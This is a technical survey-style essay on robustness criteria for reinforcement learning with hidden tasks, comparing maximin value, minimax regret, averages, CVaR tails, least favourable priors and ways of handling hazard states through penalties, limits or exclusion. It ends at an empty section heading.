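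Value iteration that assumes the worst case at each state gives the correct maximin value if the uncertainty is rectangular, which means that what is possible for one state and action doesn't depend on what holds for another. The worst case in one state then doesn't restrict what is possible in the others, so solving the states separately finds the worst case overall. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, requires independence only between states. Nature, the imagined adversary, then chooses the distributions for all of a state's actions together, knowing the policy's action probabilities but not which action will be drawn. Value iteration still works for convex uncertainty sets of this kind, but it has to maximise over random mixtures of actions, because a mixture can be better than any single action.

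This method fails without rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one unknown parameter affects two states, and the best action in one state depends on how likely the agent was to start in the other. A gamble that is bad on its own becomes worthwhile because it succeeds exactly when the other state goes badly. No calculation that treats the states separately can find this. Grand-Clément also proves that even computing the worst value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard for general uncertainty sets.

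### When the hardest task dictates everything

Maximin value is usually criticised for letting the hardest task determine how the policy behaves in all the others. Engelen, Junges and colleagues object in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that this happens even if the hard cases are unlikely or a few observations would rule them out. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't respond to the drone's policy, so planning as if it did may be too cautious.

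Rectangularity often makes this worse, because it adds tasks that nobody thought possible. The grid world has a hole at L or at R, but never at both. If we treat the two cells as independent, both can have holes, and then no policy reaches the goal. The maximin value falls from 1/2 to 0, and all policies tie, including the one that never leaves S. The added task does not change minimax regret, because the best attainable value with two holes is 0 and every policy therefore has zero regret there. The coin toss still has a worst-case regret of 1/2. However, regret is still hard to compute even when the uncertainty is rectangular.

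We can measure the loss with another of Grand-Clément's examples. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with a reward of 0, and both states lead back to the choice. The good action is the same every time. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that knows which action is good gets 4.74. For an agent that doesn't know, the best guarantee depends on how we describe the uncertainty.

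| What nature chooses | Best guaranteed value |
| --- | --- |
| Which of the two actions is good | 4.29 |
| One number $p$ between 0 and 1, the chance that the first action turns out well and the second badly | 2.37 |
| A separate chance of success for each action | 0 |

If one action is good and the other bad, the agent can toss a coin the first time and choose correctly from then on. If nature can choose any $p$, it picks 1/2, which makes the two actions equally good and leaves the agent nothing useful to learn. If the chances are separate, as full rectangularity requires, nature sets both to zero. The robust Bellman equation can't produce the figure of 4.29 because it doesn't let the agent use what it has seen. This seems like a serious limitation for hidden tasks that the agent could identify quickly.

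### Smaller uncertainty sets and best-effort policies

One reply to the complaint is that the criterion is fine and the uncertainty set is too large. If we allow at most one hole in the grid world, the maximin value goes back to 1/2. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) develops this idea for robust MDPs by coupling the uncertainty in different states, so that the worst case can't occur in every state at once. But coupled sets are no longer rectangular, so they need special structure for the MDPs to remain solvable.

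Designers can also shrink the uncertainty set without coupling anything. Those who estimate transitions from data usually use a confidence region around the estimates as the set. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) argue that this is too conservative. They instead use Bayesian inference to choose the set's size and position, and report better policies with the same guarantee.

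Abate and colleagues keep the same uncertainty set but choose more carefully among policies with the same worst value. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every possible transition function and better under at least one. A policy is "best-effort" if no other policy dominates it. In the grid world with two possible holes, falling carries no penalty, so going left from S is never worse than staying there and is better whenever L is solid. Staying at S is therefore not best-effort. They prove that, for s-rectangular uncertainty, there is always a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case.

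To find such a policy, their algorithm first solves the robust problem. If several policies tie, it solves the problem again using only those policies and the most favourable transitions. If some still tie, it compares how quickly they improve as the transitions move away from the worst case.

They tested this on grids where the agent could move in each direction with either of two actions. One action slipped with a fixed probability and the other with an unknown probability no higher than that, so the two had the same worst value. PRISM, a standard tool for analysing MDPs, chose the better action in 21% to 90% of states, depending largely on the order in which the actions were listed. Adding the favourable-case step raised this to 100%. On the largest grids, with 10,000 states, the step added about 11% to the running time.

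The best-effort rule does not lower the worst value, so there is little reason not to use it, but it only breaks exact ties. In the table of three policies, M alone has the highest worst value, so the rule still picks M, even though R does much better in two of the three tasks. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case, which would address more of the complaint but weaken the guarantee slightly.

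### Whether regret is too optimistic

Supporters of maximin value can also argue against minimising the largest regret. Kurtz and van Parys show that it can give less protection than the "nominal" decision, which ignores uncertainty and treats a prediction as correct.

Their example is choosing where to put a hub that serves customers. The cost is the average squared distance from the hub to a customer, so the best location for a known distribution of customers is its mean. The planner has a predicted distribution, and the true one may differ from it by up to a given amount. As that amount grows, minimising the worst cost moves the hub from the predicted mean towards the centre of the whole region.

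Regret, by contrast, is just the squared distance between the hub and the true mean, because the variance of the customers' locations adds the same amount to the cost of every hub and cancels out. The location with the smallest worst-case regret is therefore the centre of the set of possible means. If customers could live anywhere, this centre is the predicted mean, so minimising worst-case regret gives the nominal location and adds no protection. In a bounded region, the edges cut off part of the set of means and shift its centre. In the instance that Kurtz and van Parys plot, the resulting regret-optimal hub costs more than the nominal one if the prediction is right, and it has a higher worst-case cost for every possible size of error.

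The same thing can happen in an MDP. Suppose an agent makes one decision, and its reward depends on which of three tasks is real.

| Policy | Predicted task | Bad task | Good task | Worst value | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N | 10 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| G | 9 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 1 |

N is the nominal policy because it is best in the predicted task. Minimax regret picks G because G does much better in the good task, even though it does worse than N in the predicted task and in the worst case. Losing 1 in each of two tasks to gain 8 in the third looks reasonable in general, but not to someone who used regret to protect against a wrong prediction.

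How far this can go depends on how much the best attainable values differ between tasks. Suppose they all lie between $m$ and $m+d$, and the maximin value is $v$. The maximin policy has a regret of at most $m+d-v$ in every task. The minimax regret policy's worst-case regret can't be higher than that, so its value in every task is at least

$$m-(m+d-v)=v-d.$$

So the worst-case value of the minimax-regret policy is at most $d$ below that of the maximin policy, and hence at most $d$ below that of the nominal policy. In the original grid world, $V^*=1$ in both tasks, so $d=0$ and the two criteria agree. The objection matters for families in which $V^*$ is much higher in some tasks than in others.

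Kurtz and van Parys's remedy is to change the comparator. They consider a range of uncertainty sets around the prediction, from small to large. For each size, they take the best worst-case result that any decision can guarantee over that set and measure how far the chosen decision falls short of it. They call this gap adversarial regret. In terms of values, for a set of tasks $\mathcal M_\rho$ of size $\rho$, it is

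$$A(\pi,\rho)=\max_{\pi'}\min_{M\in\mathcal M_\rho}V(M,\pi')-\min_{M\in\mathcal M_\rho}V(M,\pi).$$

They then minimise the largest gap over all sizes, optionally allowing a larger gap for larger sets. In the three-task table, let the small set contain only the predicted task and the large set contain all three. N has an adversarial regret of 0 for both sets and G has 1, so this rule picks N.

The method's advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance how wrong the prediction might be. In the hub example, it keeps the gap below about 0.046 for every size of error. Kurtz and van Parys also tested it on knapsack problems with 50 items and random costs. On normally distributed data, it gave a better trade-off between average and worst cost than ordinary robust optimisation or minimax regret. Their results are a problem for maximin value too, because the robust decisions that did well on new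 data came from uncertainty sets so small that they contained none of the training data. The formal guarantee therefore covered none of the test cases either.

It is less clear how well the remedy would work in MDPs. If the set for each size is rectangular, checking a policy's adversarial regret at a given size is straightforward, because the robust Bellman equation gives the best guarantee and a version with the policy held fixed gives that policy's worst value. Finding the policy that minimises the largest gap is harder, because the same policy has to do well against sets of different sizes and a single robust Bellman calculation handles only one set. There may also be no policy that stays close to the best guarantee at every size, in which case even the policy that minimises the largest gap would have a large gap at some size.

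## The case for averages, tails and priors

People who prefer averages object that tasks usually have probabilities, even if nobody knows them exactly. Minimax regret and maximin value ignore these probabilities, and so give up performance in common tasks to protect against rare ones. In the earlier table of three policies, suppose T3 comes up 1% of the time. Policy A then falls short of the best attainable value by 0.07 on average, and R by 2.99, but minimax regret still selects R.

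### Average regret is average value

Averaging regret might look like a compromise between the two camps, but it gives exactly the same ranking as averaging value. If task $M_i$ has probability $p_i$, then

$$\sum_i p_i\,\mathrm{reg}(M_i,\pi)=\sum_i p_i\,V^*(M_i)-\sum_i p_i\,V(M_i,\pi).$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest average regret also has the highest average value. With equal weights, the best attainable values in the table average 7.33. Subtracting each policy's average value (5 for A, 4.67 for R and 2 for M) gives average regrets of 2.33 for A, 2.67 for R and 5.33 for M.

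This makes the average easy to use, because nobody has to know $V^*$ to rank policies. It also removes the menu problem, because a new policy that raises the best attainable value in one task adds the same amount to every other policy's average regret and leaves their order unchanged. Normalised regret is different, because dividing each task's regret by its range effectively reweights the task.

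Averages can also be much easier to optimise. Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, consider hidden tasks that share their transitions and differ only in reward. A policy's average value is then its value in a single MDP whose reward is the average of the possible rewards, and any standard algorithm can solve that MDP. This shortcut fails if the transitions differ, because the best policy may then have to infer the task from its history.

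### Tails

In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) argue that the plain average can hide poor results. If 10% of a company's clients get poor results, that may put off new clients even though the average is high. They also object to the worst case, because it depends on a single task and nothing may help there, as with a patient whom no treatment can save. Such tasks are a problem for maximin value but not for minimax regret, which they don't affect.

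Their criterion is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average value over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(M,\pi)\;\big|\;V(M,\pi)\le q_\alpha\bigr]$$

Here $M$ is a random task and $q_\alpha$ is the cut-off below which a fraction $\alpha$ of the values fall. In a finite family, the cut-off may split a task's probability, so that only part of it counts. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the ordinary average, and letting $\alpha$ shrink towards 0 gives the worst value. The cut-off itself is called the "value at risk". *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (2023) prefers CVaR to value at risk, partly because CVaR handles extreme tails better. The cut-off stays the same however bad the tasks beyond it become.

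One can define a tail of regrets in the same way, by averaging the largest fraction $\alpha$ of them. Unlike the two averages, the two tails can rank policies differently. The table below assumes that T1, T2 and T3 are equally likely.

| $\alpha$ | Tail value of A, R, M | Choice | Tail regret of A, R, M | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5, 4.67, 2 | A | 2.33, 2.67, 5.33 | A |
| 0.85 | 4.12, 4.25, 2 | R | 2.75, 2.78, 6.27 | A |
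| 0.4 | −2.5, 1.17, 2 | M | 5.83, 3, 8 | R |
| 1/3 or less | −5, 0, 2 | M | 7, 3, 8 | R |

A tail criterion over tasks doesn't protect against bad luck within a task. In the grid world, the coin toss has a value of 1/2 in both tasks, so its CVaR over tasks is 1/2 for every $\alpha$, although half of all runs end in the hole. The distinction also matters for training, because changing the policy changes how likely a bad episode is but not how likely a task is. Greenberg and colleagues prove that tail criteria over tasks therefore avoid a bias that affects gradient methods for tails over episodes.

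The measured benefits of tail methods are modest in one comparison. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) tests a simulated robot on 80 random destinations and reports only the average and the worst half, because worst-case results vary too much between runs. Its best tail method had an average return of −19.2, compared with −21.1 for a standard method called MAML. On the worst half, the returns were −28.4 and −29.2. That 0.8 gain is smaller than the reported uncertainty in MAML's figure (1.37, with four runs), so the method helped the average more clearly than the tail it was meant to improve.

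We can also describe CVaR as a game against an adversary who changes the task probabilities but may multiply each by at most $1/\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\min_{\beta}\sum_i \beta_i\,V(M_i,\pi),\qquad 0\le\beta_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\quad \sum_i\beta_i=1$$

At $\alpha=1$ the adversary can't change anything, and once $\alpha$ is below the smallest $p_i$ the adversary can put all the probability on one task. *ACReL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar game for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the adversary's budget sets the tolerance for risk.

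### The least favourable prior

If the adversary may choose any probabilities, the criterion becomes a worst case. We can still connect minimax regret to averaging by asking which probabilities the adversary would choose if it had to commit before seeing the policy.

Suppose we may run A with probability $a$ and R otherwise, drawing once before the start. The expected regret is $3(1-a)$ in T1 and T2, and $7a+2(1-a)=2+5a$ in T3. The first falls as $a$ grows and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

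$$3-3a=2+5a\quad\Rightarrow\quad a=\tfrac18,\qquad \text{regret}=\tfrac{21}{8}=2.625.$$

So running A an eighth of the time lowers the worst-case regret from 3 to 2.625. No other mixture does better, including those that use M. To see this, suppose T3 has probability $w$ and the other two tasks have a total probability of $1-w$. The average regrets are then $7w$ for A, $3-w$ for R and $8(1-w)$ for M. At $w=3/8$ these are 2.625, 2.625 and 5, so every mixture has an average regret of at least 2.625. Its worst-case regret is at least as high as its average.

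The prior with 3/8 on T3 is "least favourable", meaning that it makes the lowest attainable average regret as high as possible. If $w$ is lower, A has an average regret below 2.625, and if $w$ is higher, R does. Under this prior the mixture of A and R is Bayes-optimal, so no policy has a higher average value. Someone who minimises worst-case regret therefore acts like someone who maximises average value and believes T3 has probability 3/8.

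The converse isn't true, because A alone and R alone are also Bayes-optimal under this prior, and their worst-case regrets are 7 and 3. Eysenbach and colleagues seem to overlook this. Their method for maximising the worst value approximates the least favourable prior, then returns a Bayes-optimal policy for it. The theorem they cite also requires the policy's average loss under the prior to equal its largest loss. In the table, the mixture meets this condition but A and R don't. So even with the right prior, the last step of the method can return the wrong policy.

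This problem disappears if there is only one Bayes-optimal policy. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study someone who sees a signal about a yes-or-no question without knowing its accuracy $x$, which is between 1/2 (useless) and 1 (perfect). Both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the regret of believing the signal with probability $b$ is $(x-b)^2$. The least favourable prior puts half its weight on $x=1/2$ and half on $x=1$. The only best response to this prior is the average accuracy, $b=3/4$, whose regret is at most 1/16 for every $x$.

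### When the two sides agree

The general result is a minimax theorem:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{M}\;\mathrm{reg}(M,\pi)\;=\;\max_{\beta}\min_{\pi}\sum_{M}\beta(M)\,\mathrm{reg}(M,\pi)$$

The left side is the minimax regret. On the right, nature picks a prior $\beta$ first and the agent responds with the best policy for it. The right side is never larger, but the two are equal only under certain conditions. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) prove equality for a finite set of tasks with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed finite horizon, provided policies may randomise and use the whole history. Any such policy is equivalent to a lottery over finitely many deterministic ones, so the problem is a finite game like the one above, but much larger.

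The theorem can fail without randomisation. For deterministic policies in the original grid world, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/2.

*Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to infinite families of tasks. The extension requires the parameters that describe the tasks to form a compact set (roughly, bounded and including its edges), and regret to be bounded and to vary continuously with those parameters. Nature must also be free to choose any distribution over the tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether equality holds when nature can choose only from a particular family of distributions, as in some of the experiments below.

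### Finding the worst-case prior

An obvious method is to let the agent and nature take turns responding to each other's latest choice, but this can cycle. In the table, if the agent chooses M, nature responds with T1, where M does worst. The agent then switches to A, which is best for T1, and nature responds with T3, where A does worst. M is best for T3, so the agent switches back to M, and it alternates between the two forever without trying R. Eysenbach and colleagues saw similar cycling in a simulated navigation task with 18 possible reward functions.

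In fictitious play, each side responds to the average of the other's past choices. Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to a solution of any finite zero-sum game. In tests, the method reached the best worst-case return when the agent was a simple point, but failed when it was a car that was harder to steer. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) applies the same idea to choosing medical or social treatments. At every step, its algorithm bounds how far the current rule's regret is from the minimax regret of a discretised version of the problem.

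Kleine Buening and colleagues use two other methods. When they can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for any prior, they search for the least favourable prior with cutting planes. A fixed policy's average regret is linear in the prior, so a single computation can rule out a large part of the search space. In the table, the search might begin at $w=1/2$, where R is best with an average regret of 2.5. R's average regret is lower for every larger $w$, so the least favourable prior can't be above 1/2. At $w=1/4$, A is best, and its average regret is lower for every smaller $w$, which rules out priors below 1/4. The midpoint of the remaining interval is 3/8, which is the least favourable prior. With more tasks, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability.

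Their other method is gradient descent-ascent, which changes the policy a little to lower average regret, then moves the prior a little towards tasks with high regret, and repeats. They prove that, for a finite set of tasks and a policy with separate parameters for every history, the method approaches a point where small changes no longer help much, though the policy there may not be the best one. They have no guarantee for infinite families with neural-network policies.

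They report three experiments:

- In a two-armed bandit, where the agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown success rates, the worst prior at a discount of 0.9 was approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm. This is close to uniform but slightly favours extreme success rates. The worst priors made the arms as hard to tell apart as possible, and their exact shape depended on the discount and the number of arms.
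- In five sets of 16 random MDPs, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the policy that was optimal for a uniform prior. An exactly computed minimax policy can't lose this comparison, so the result is informative only about the size of the gap.
- In an infinite family of MDPs with 5 states, 2 actions and 1,000 steps, they compared policies under six different priors, and the approximate minimax policy was the most robust overall. This is better evidence that the approach is useful, since nothing guaranteed the result.

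### Unknown teammates

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies this approach to an agent that must cooperate with partners it has never met, and treats each combination of partners as a task. The paper compares three training targets: average value under a uniform prior, worst value and worst-case regret.

One reason to prefer regret is that an adversary maximising it ignores partners who make success impossible, since they cause no regret. An adversary maximising harm could always choose those partners, and the agent would then learn nothing. However, calculating regret takes a lot of computation because it requires the best response to every combination of partners.

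In the first experiment, the agent plays three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 4 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. All computations are exact. Each cell below gives the result with the training partners, then with 512 new partners similar to them.

| Training target | Average value | Worst value | Worst-case regret |
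| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform average | 8.54 / 8.07 | 2.00 / 2.48 | 4.97 / 5.63 |
| Worst value | 7.69 / 8.34 | 3.00 / 3.00 | 9.00 / 9.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 8.23 / 7.96 | 2.26 / 2.78 | 3.79 / 4.35 |

With the training partners, the policy trained for each target does best on that target's measure. With new partners, the policy trained for worst value also has the highest average. But it mostly defects, because its worst-case prior contains only a partner that always defects, so it never learned what to do with a cooperative one. Two copies of a policy that always defects get 3 each, while two that always cooperate get 12 each, which would account for the regret of 9. Villin and colleagues note that another policy might keep the same worst value and do better elsewhere. The best-effort rule described earlier is meant to find such a policy.

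In their second experiment, a cooking game with neural-network policies, the worst-value target did best on most measures. On a set of standard test partners, it reached a worst value of 225 and a worst-case regret of 118, compared with 149 and 187 for the regret target and 106 and 228 for the uniform average. Training for worst value gave lower regret than training for regret, possibly because Villin and colleagues had to approximate the best responses, which made the regret estimates unreliable. The uniform target also had the lowest average of the three on its own training partners, which couldn't happen with perfect optimisation. These results are therefore better evidence about which target is easier to train on than about which criterion is right.

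### Where the prior comes from

A designer who averages regret over tasks can often take the prior from records of how often each task has come up. Without records, the designer can follow Savage and use their own opinion of the probabilities. Even a rough opinion may be enough. If T3 has a probability of at most $q$, and $q$ is below 3/8, then A's average regret is at most $7q$, and no mixture of the three policies can guarantee less. For $q=0.1$ this bound is 0.7, well below the minimax regret of 2.625. A uniform prior adopted for lack of information is harder to defend, because it depends on how the designer happened to divide up the tasks.

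Those who minimise worst-case regret can answer that their prior comes out of the calculation and nobody has to believe it. It would often be a strange thing to believe. In the problem that Che and colleagues study, the least favourable prior puts probability 0.5 on the signal being useless if the person will see one signal, and 0.59 if they will see two. In large samples, it replaces the perfect signal with one whose accuracy gets closer to 1/2 as the sample grows. Yet the number of signals someone plans to collect has no bearing on how accurate they are. This caution also slows learning when the signals are informative. The person still learns the answer, but their error after $n$ signals shrinks roughly like $e^{-C\sqrt n}$, whereas it would shrink exponentially in $n$ if they knew the accuracy.

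For supporters of worst-case guarantees, the best argument against using past records is that frequencies can change. Villin and colleagues prove that if every new partner is similar to some training partner, worst-case guarantees carry over with a limited loss, whatever the new frequencies are. Average performance may not carry over, since all the new partners might resemble the worst one from training. In practice, the guarantee can be very weak. In their prisoner's dilemma, it allows a loss of 11.25 for worst value and 22.5 for regret, although no player can earn more than 15 in total.

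A tail criterion lets a designer use the records without fully trusting them. Choosing $\alpha$ amounts to assuming that no task will be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as it was in the records. If T3 made up 1% of past tasks, $\alpha=0.1$ allows for it to make up to 10% of future tasks, and a designer who uses the tail of regrets still chooses A.

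## How hazard states should count

A designer has to decide how to combine value and safety. In the earlier table of three policies, suppose the low values of A and R in task T3 come from hazard states, which exist only in that task. A enters one with probability 0.1, R with probability 0.02 and M never. Minimax regret can then pick A, R or M, depending on how the designer counts those probabilities.

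### Penalties, limits and exclusion

Let $h(M,\pi)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ ever enters a hazard state in task $M$, and let $V(M,\pi)$ be its value before any penalty. A penalty subtracts an amount $c$ for entering a hazard:

$$V_c(M,\pi)=V(M,\pi)-c\,h(M,\pi)$$

Regret then uses $V_c$ for both the policy and the comparator. A limit leaves the values alone and restricts which policies are allowed:

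$$h(M,\pi)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }M\in\mathcal M$$

Absolute exclusion allows no risk at all:

$$h(M,\pi)=0\quad\text{for every }M\in\mathcal M$$

The limit must apply to every task separately, because a policy can meet it on average and still break it in one task. A's hazard probability averages only 0.033 over three equally likely tasks, so A would pass a limit of 0.05 on the average, although it exceeds 0.05 in T3.

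Researchers usually write limits as a constrained MDP (CMDP), in which the agent maximises its return while keeping the expected discounted total cost below a threshold. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this form. If the cost is 1 on first entering a hazard and there is no discounting, the expected cost equals $h$. Discounting weakens the limit for late hazards. With $\gamma=0.99$, first entering a hazard at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the total cost, so a threshold of 0.05 permits up to a 37% chance of doing so.

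In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2026), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues object that limits on expected cost still permit rare catastrophes, so they require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. The agent must therefore avoid both failure states and any state from which it can't be sure of avoiding failure later. An action is safe only if every state it might lead to is safe in this sense. Oh and colleagues enforce this rule with a filter that replaces only unsafe actions, and prove that the best policy under a perfect filter does as well as the best safe policy. The same filter can serve many tasks if they share transitions and hazards. But the hole in the grid world moves between tasks, and without the "look" action, a filter that must be safe in both never lets the agent reach the goal.

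Exclusion is the extreme case of both other treatments, with $\varepsilon=0$ or an infinite $c$. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves the equivalence for infinite penalties, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent breaks the constraint. If every policy risks a hazard in some task where an informed agent could have avoided it, an infinite penalty gives all policies infinite worst-case regret, whereas a finite penalty can still rank them. Even deciding whether there is a policy that avoids hazards in all tasks can be hard.

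### The three policies with hazards

| Policy | Value in T1 and T2 | Chance of a hazard in T3 | Value in T3 | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0.1 | $1-0.1c$ | $1+0.1c$ |
| R | 7 | 0.02 | $1.2-0.02c$ | the larger of 3 and $0.8+0.02c$ |
| M | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The earlier table is the case $c=60$. Among these three policies, minimax regret picks A when $c$ is below 20, R when it is between 20 and 360, and M when it is above 360. As in the grid world, the choice of policy depends on the size of the penalty. The uniform average has the same problem, and its choice changes at 72.5 and 460. Maximin value picks M for every $c$, including zero, because M already has the highest value in T3.

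Often nobody knows $c$. Huang and colleagues maximise the worst value in that case, which leads their agent to avoid states that might be harmful. We can also apply minimax regret by treating each possible $c$ as a separate task. In the table, the regrets of A and R in T3 rise with $c$, so only the largest possible $c$ matters. Minimax regret picks R if $c$ could be anything up to 200, and M if it could be anything up to 500.

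A limit of 0.05 excludes only A. With no penalty in the values, R has a worst-case regret of 3 and M has 8, so minimax regret picks R. The same is true for any limit from 0.02 to just below 0.1. A lower limit leaves only M, and a limit of 0.1 or more allows A again. The answer therefore depends on the limit too, but rescaling the rewards in T3 doesn't change which policies meet it. This is an advantage over a penalty when the rewards have no natural unit.

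With randomisation, A can still run some of the time. Running A with probability 0.375 and R otherwise gives a hazard probability of exactly 0.05 in T3 and lowers the worst-case regret to 1.875. To rule out A entirely, one would have to apply the limit to each policy in the lottery separately.

### Which safe policy to compare with

Under absolute exclusion only M remains, so there is nothing left to choose. But its worst-case regret could be 8 or 0, depending on the comparator. Let $\Pi_M$ be the policies that avoid hazards in task $M$, and $\Pi_{\text{all}}$ those that avoid them in every task. The two regrets in task $M$ are

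$$\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_M}V(M,\pi')-V(M,\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_{\text{all}}}V(M,\pi')-V(M,\pi).$$

A never enters a hazard in T1 or T2, so it belongs to $\Pi_M$ there, and M falls short of it by 8. This gap is how much the agent could lose by not knowing its task. An agent that knew its task could run A in T1 and T2 and M in T3 without ever entering a hazard.

M is the only member of $\Pi_{\text{all}}$, so its regret against that set is 0. We can use this figure to check whether another policy that meets the same requirement could have done better, but not whether the requirement greatly reduces performance or whether identifying the task would be worthwhile. A designer deciding whether to install a sensor therefore needs the regret of 8, although the regret of 0 is the right one for choosing among permitted policies.

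When several policies are safe everywhere, the comparator can also change the choice. In the earlier example, adding Z to X and Y moved the choice from X to Y. Suppose X and Y are safe in both tasks, but Z is safe only in the second, where it does best. Minimax regret then selects X if regret is measured against $\Pi_{\text{all}}$, which excludes Z, and Y if it is measured against the best safe policy for each task.

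A comparator with no safety requirement can be worse still. Suppose we add a policy to the three-policy table with values 0, 0 and 30, and it is certain to enter a hazard in T3. The limit of 0.05 forbids using it. With an unrestricted comparator and no penalty, it still raises R's worst-case regret to 28.8 and M's to 28, so the choice moves from R to M. It seems wrong for a forbidden policy to have this effect, so the comparator should at least meet the safety requirement in the task where it serves as the standard.

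The two safe comparators agree when tasks share their transitions and hazards and differ only in reward, because a policy that is safe in one task is then safe in all of them. Lindner and colleagues work in this setting. They infer a set of safe policies from demonstrations and measure the value lost to their caution by defining regret as the best value in the true safe set minus the best value in the inferred one.

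### How large a penalty must be

One could choose a penalty for hazard states just large enough to make the agent avoid them. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) consider undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches one of several final states, some of them unsafe. They call a policy safe if, from every starting state, no other policy is less likely to end in an unsafe state. A safe policy may therefore still fail sometimes if the environment is random. They look for the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the task's other rewards, as long as those lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$.

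Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability $C$ is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely, where the difference for each pair of policies is measured at the state where it is largest. The reward for entering an unsafe state should then be just below

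$$\bar R=\min\Bigl\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\Bigr\}.$$

A riskier policy can gain at most about $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ in other rewards, but it raises the chance of an unsafe ending by at least $C$. A penalty for unsafe endings larger than about $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D/C$ therefore outweighs any possible gain.

In their example, a short chain of states, the safe goal is two steps away, an unsafe state is one step away, and each ordinary step gives a reward of $-1$. If the reward for entering the unsafe state is at least $-1$, the agent goes there, because $-1$ is better than $-2$. It prefers the safe goal once that reward is below $-2$. The formula gives exactly this threshold, since $D=2$ and $C=1$. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar interpretation for environments without randomness, where its penalty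 multiplier is the number of extra steps the agent may take to avoid a bad region.

The minimum in the definition of $C$ should cover only pairs of policies that differ in safety. As written, $C$ is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, which happens in any grid with two safe routes.

A more serious problem is that Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim the converse, that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for all task rewards, which is false. If steps in the chain have zero reward and reaching the safe goal earns a reward of 1, the formula still gives $-2$, but the agent heads for the safe goal even with no penalty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) make a weaker claim in a poster also titled *ROSARL*. They place the smallest sufficient penalty between two bounds based on $D$ and $C$, and state that finding it accurately is NP-hard.

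In practice they avoid computing $D$ and $C$, since both depend on every possible policy. Their algorithm tracks the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far. It sets the reward for entering an unsafe state to the lowest value minus the highest, or to the lowest reward seen if that is even lower. This treats $C$ as 1. In a random environment, accidents lower the value estimates, which makes the penalty larger. The penalty has no cap, so it could keep growing if the agent often visited a state from which it couldn't escape the hazard. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep essentially the same rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*.

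The 2023 experiments tested the rule in three environments:

- In a small grid with lava, the agent's move was replaced by a random one a quarter of the time. Small fixed penalties gave unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty was a good compromise. The learned penalty also grew as the moves became more random.
- In a simulated robot task where hitting a hazard ended the episode, the method had a much lower failure rate than an ordinary learner (TRPO) and two constrained ones (CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian), even with the constrained methods' cost threshold at 0. Its returns were lower.
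- In a simpler robot task with one large hazard, random moves had little effect on its failure rate or returns.

The second result is good evidence that setting a threshold of zero doesn't make a constrained learner meet it. It is weaker evidence for this particular penalty, because the comparison didn't include a larger penalty chosen by hand. When hazards didn't end the episode, a case the theory doesn't cover, the method still had fewer violations than the other methods but struggled to earn reward.

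The theory covers one set of transitions at a time, which is a limitation when the task is hidden. In the three-policy table, avoidance is optimal in each task separately even with a penalty of zero, since M is the best policy in T3 and the other tasks have no hazards. But minimax regret doesn't select M until $c$ exceeds 360.

If the designer may mix policies, no finite penalty is enough to exclude R. M has a regret of 8 in T1 and T2 and 0 in T3, so running R occasionally always lowers the largest regret. At $c=1000$, the minimax regret mixture runs R 31% of the time and has a hazard probability of 0.6% in T3. This happens because the least favourable prior puts less weight on T3 as $c$ grows (19% at $c=1000$), which partly cancels the larger penalty. A designer who wants to exclude hazard states for a hidden task should therefore do so directly rather than rely on a penalty.

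### Whether a penalty can replace a limit

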